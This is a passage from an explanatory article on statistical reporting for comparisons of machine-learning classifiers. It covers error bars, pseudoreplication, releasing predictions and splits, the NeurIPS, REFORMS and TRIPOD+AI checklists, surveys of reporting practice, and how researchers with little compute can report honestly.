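| Random forest | 89.0 ± 2.2% | 1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) | 42 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 88.5 ± 2.3% | 2.0 points (−0.7 to 4.7) | 42 minutes |
| Softmax regression | 86.0 ± 2.5% | 4.5 points (1.8 to 7.2) | 42 minutes |
| Decision tree | 83.0 ± 2.7% | 7.5 points (4.8 to 10.2) | 42 minutes |

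One decimal place is enough. The standard error of the network's mean accuracy is more than one percentage point, so writing 90.53% would suggest more precision than the experiment has.

The table has no bold type because bolding only the network's score would suggest a clear winner. Christodoulou and colleagues examined papers on classifying and outlining medical images and found that more than 80% bolded the best result.

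### What the text must state

"We used 10-fold cross-validation" is not an adequate description of an experiment, as Baygin and colleagues point out. Readers also need to know what counts as an independent case, which data each preparation step used, how many examples each class has, how the researchers handled missing values, and how they combined the fold scores. For a comparison of classifiers, the paper should state at least the following:

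- what changed between runs (the split, the seed, the hyperparameters or all three)
- whether "±" means a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a confidence interval, and how many runs it comes from
- the search range for each classifier, the number of settings tried, and the data used to choose among them
- the number of failed runs, the rule for identifying them, and whether the averages include them
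- the accuracy of always guessing the most common class
- the hardware, the time per run and the total computing time, including experiments that the paper leaves out

The reported sample size should be the number of independent examples. In the invented experiment, ten test sets of 200 give 2,000 predictions per classifier, but these come from only 1,000 examples. Treating all 2,000 predictions as independent is what Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari gives a more extreme case, in which a student simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of one million, although the sample size is one.

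### Releasing predictions and splits

The researcher should also publish every prediction. For the invented experiment, this takes a file of 2,000 rows, one for each test example in each split. Each row contains the split number, an example number, the true class and the five classifiers' predictions. A second file lists the training examples in each split.

With the predictions, a later reader can:

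- count the examples on which only one of two classifiers was right, and run McNemar's test for any split
- calculate the lead and interval for a pair that the paper didn't compare, such as the forest and the support vector machine
- find each classifier's accuracy on each class, or its total cost if some errors are worse than others
- use the disagreement rate to plan how large a follow-up experiment must be
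- list the examples that all five classifiers got wrong, some of which may have incorrect labels

With the splits and the original data, another researcher can train a new classifier on the same training sets and calculate its paired differences from the original five classifiers without retraining them.

A promise to share files on request is a poor substitute for publishing them. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. The data never arrived for 93% of those papers.

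Released code doesn't always solve the problem either. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue on predicting children's life outcomes. Its editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven. A file of predictions remains usable even if the code no longer runs. If the data are private, the researcher may still be able to publish the predictions, with each example identified only by an arbitrary number.

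### What the official checklists require

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. In the 2026 version, authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify the answer. One question is whether the paper reports properly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance.

To answer yes to the NeurIPS paper checklist's question on statistical significance, authors need to report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Other checklist questions cover data splits, hyperparameters and computing resources. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more computing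 than the reported experiments, for example on failed experiments.

According to *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the 2021 checklist had only one line on statistics, about error bars such as those across random seeds. The 2023 version added other information about statistical significance. Recht found the original question about error bars reasonable because it helps separate stable results from wildly variable ones, but he objected to the additional statistics.

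Authors can still answer yes to the current question after running a network with ten seeds on one split, even though this leaves out the variation from the data, which is usually larger. But they must state that the error bars cover only seeds, so a careful reader can spot the omission.

*REFORMS* is a checklist of 32 items, written by 19 researchers, for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It asks for details of the splits or folds, the tuning and the method of choosing the final model, along with evidence that the baselines are appropriate. It also asks for uncertainty estimates and an explanation of how they were calculated, and it favors reporting uncertainty over reporting significance tests alone.

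The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which has 27 main items and replaces a 2015 version. Collins and colleagues stress that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, lists it as the one for prediction models. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that measures how completely a study follows the guideline.

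| | NeurIPS, 2026 | *REFORMS*, 2023 | *TRIPOD+AI*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | no minimum number | no minimum number | no minimum number |
| Splits | the splits and other test details | the splits or folds, the size of each part, and how the researchers kept related cases together | how the researchers divided the data, with the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis |
| Tuning | the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | the tuning of the reported models and the baselines | all model-building steps, including tuning |
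| Uncertainty | error bars, intervals or tests for the main claims, or a reason for leaving them out | uncertainty estimates and how the researchers calculated them | confidence intervals for each model's performance |

None of the three checklists explicitly requires an interval for the difference between two classifiers, although that interval matters most for ranking them. A paper could satisfy all three while giving only separate intervals for the network and the forest.

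### How far practice falls short

Fewer than 14% of healthcare studies used cross-validation, according to *Systematic Reviews of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Kolasa, Admassu and colleagues, 2023). The paper combined 220 earlier reviews covering 10,963 studies, of which 1,325 used *k*-fold cross-validation and 205 used leave-one-out.

The true share of studies that used cross-validation is probably higher, because Kolasa and colleagues mostly relied on what the reviews mentioned, and only 103 of the 220 reviews reported any testing within the original dataset. Those 103 reviews identified 4,992 studies that did such testing, about 31% of which used cross-validation. A study without cross-validation isn't necessarily unsound, since one large test set can be enough.

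*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct survey. Pairs of researchers read all 221 of the 2023 MICCAI conference's papers on image segmentation, which means outlining structures such as organs or tumours. Of these papers, 55% reported no measure of variability and only one gave confidence intervals. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but most of these didn't explain how they had calculated it. Yet 83% claimed that their method outperformed the best existing ones.

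Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the missing intervals for 77 of the papers. The typical 95% interval for the best method was three times as wide as that method's lead over the runner-up, and in 65% of the papers the runner-up's mean lay inside that interval. The calculation ignores the pairing, so it doesn't prove that those methods were tied, but it does show that readers can learn little from the published averages alone.

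Other surveys also report problems with small test sets. Eve and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 in chest images. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and one of the three main causes was testing on a single held-out set.

Checklists may help, but the evidence is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose above 75%, though other changes may have contributed. *Confidence intervals uncovered* quotes a report that 36% of papers that year stated that error bars did not apply to their results. MICCAI's checklist also has an item for error bars or a similar measure, but more than half of the conference's 2023 segmentation papers had none.

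The newest papers in these surveys date from 2023, so current practice may be better or worse.

### When only one to three network runs are affordable

A researcher who can train the network only once should compare the two trained models and say so. On split 1 of the invented experiment, the network was right on 183 of the 200 test examples and the forest on 177. Suppose that only the network was right on 12 examples and only the forest on 6. An honest summary would be:

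> We trained each classifier once. The trained network was right on 183 of 200 test examples and the trained forest on 177 (McNemar's test, p = 0.24). We did not measure how much either result would change with another split or seed.

With two or three runs, each should use a new split and a new seed, and the paper should list every score. A standard deviation from three runs can be badly wrong. On the first three invented splits, the network led by 3, 2 and 3 points, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Over all ten splits it is 2.0. The summary could read:

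> On three random splits, the network scored 91.5%, 89.5% and 93.0%, and the forest scored 88.5%, 87.5% and 90.0%. The network scored higher each time, but three splits of one dataset are too few to show that it is generally more accurate. We stopped at three because each network run took six days.

Running the forest on 100 splits takes little compute and shows how much its score depends on the choice of data. The network's score may vary by a different amount, so the researcher shouldn't put the forest's error bar on it. The researcher should then answer "no" to the NeurIPS checklist's question about error bars and explain that repeated runs of the network would take too much compute. NeurIPS gives this as an example of an acceptable justification and notes that answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

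### Do strict standards favour well-funded groups?

This objection is strongest for a network that takes a week to train. Ten splits with 50 settings and five inner folds require 2,510 trainings, or about 48 years on one machine. Even a single search over 50 settings followed by ten runs would take 60 weeks. A company with hundreds of machines could finish either version far sooner. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers can run only a few trainings, so a fixed minimum of ten runs would exclude many of them.

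The objection is much weaker for small tables of data. The invented comparison, including tuning, takes about 24 hours on one machine. Most items on the reporting list, such as explaining "±" or giving the score of a constant guess, need no extra training.

Incomplete reporting also favours wealthy groups. A laboratory that can afford to try 1,000 settings or 100 seeds can publish the best result without mentioning the rest, and a smaller group that tried ten settings will seem to have a worse method. Reporting the tuning budget lets readers see this advantage.

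A fair rule would limit a paper's claims to what its runs support instead of requiring a fixed number of runs. The NeurIPS checklist is already close to this rule, and its organisers promise to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Under the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, reviewers should also consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses.

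Groups with only one run will still be at some disadvantage, because they can make only a narrow claim and reviewers may find a broader one more impressive. Shared splits can reduce this disadvantage. If five small groups each run the same network on a different two of the ten published splits and release their predictions, together they provide the same evidence as one group that runs it on all ten.
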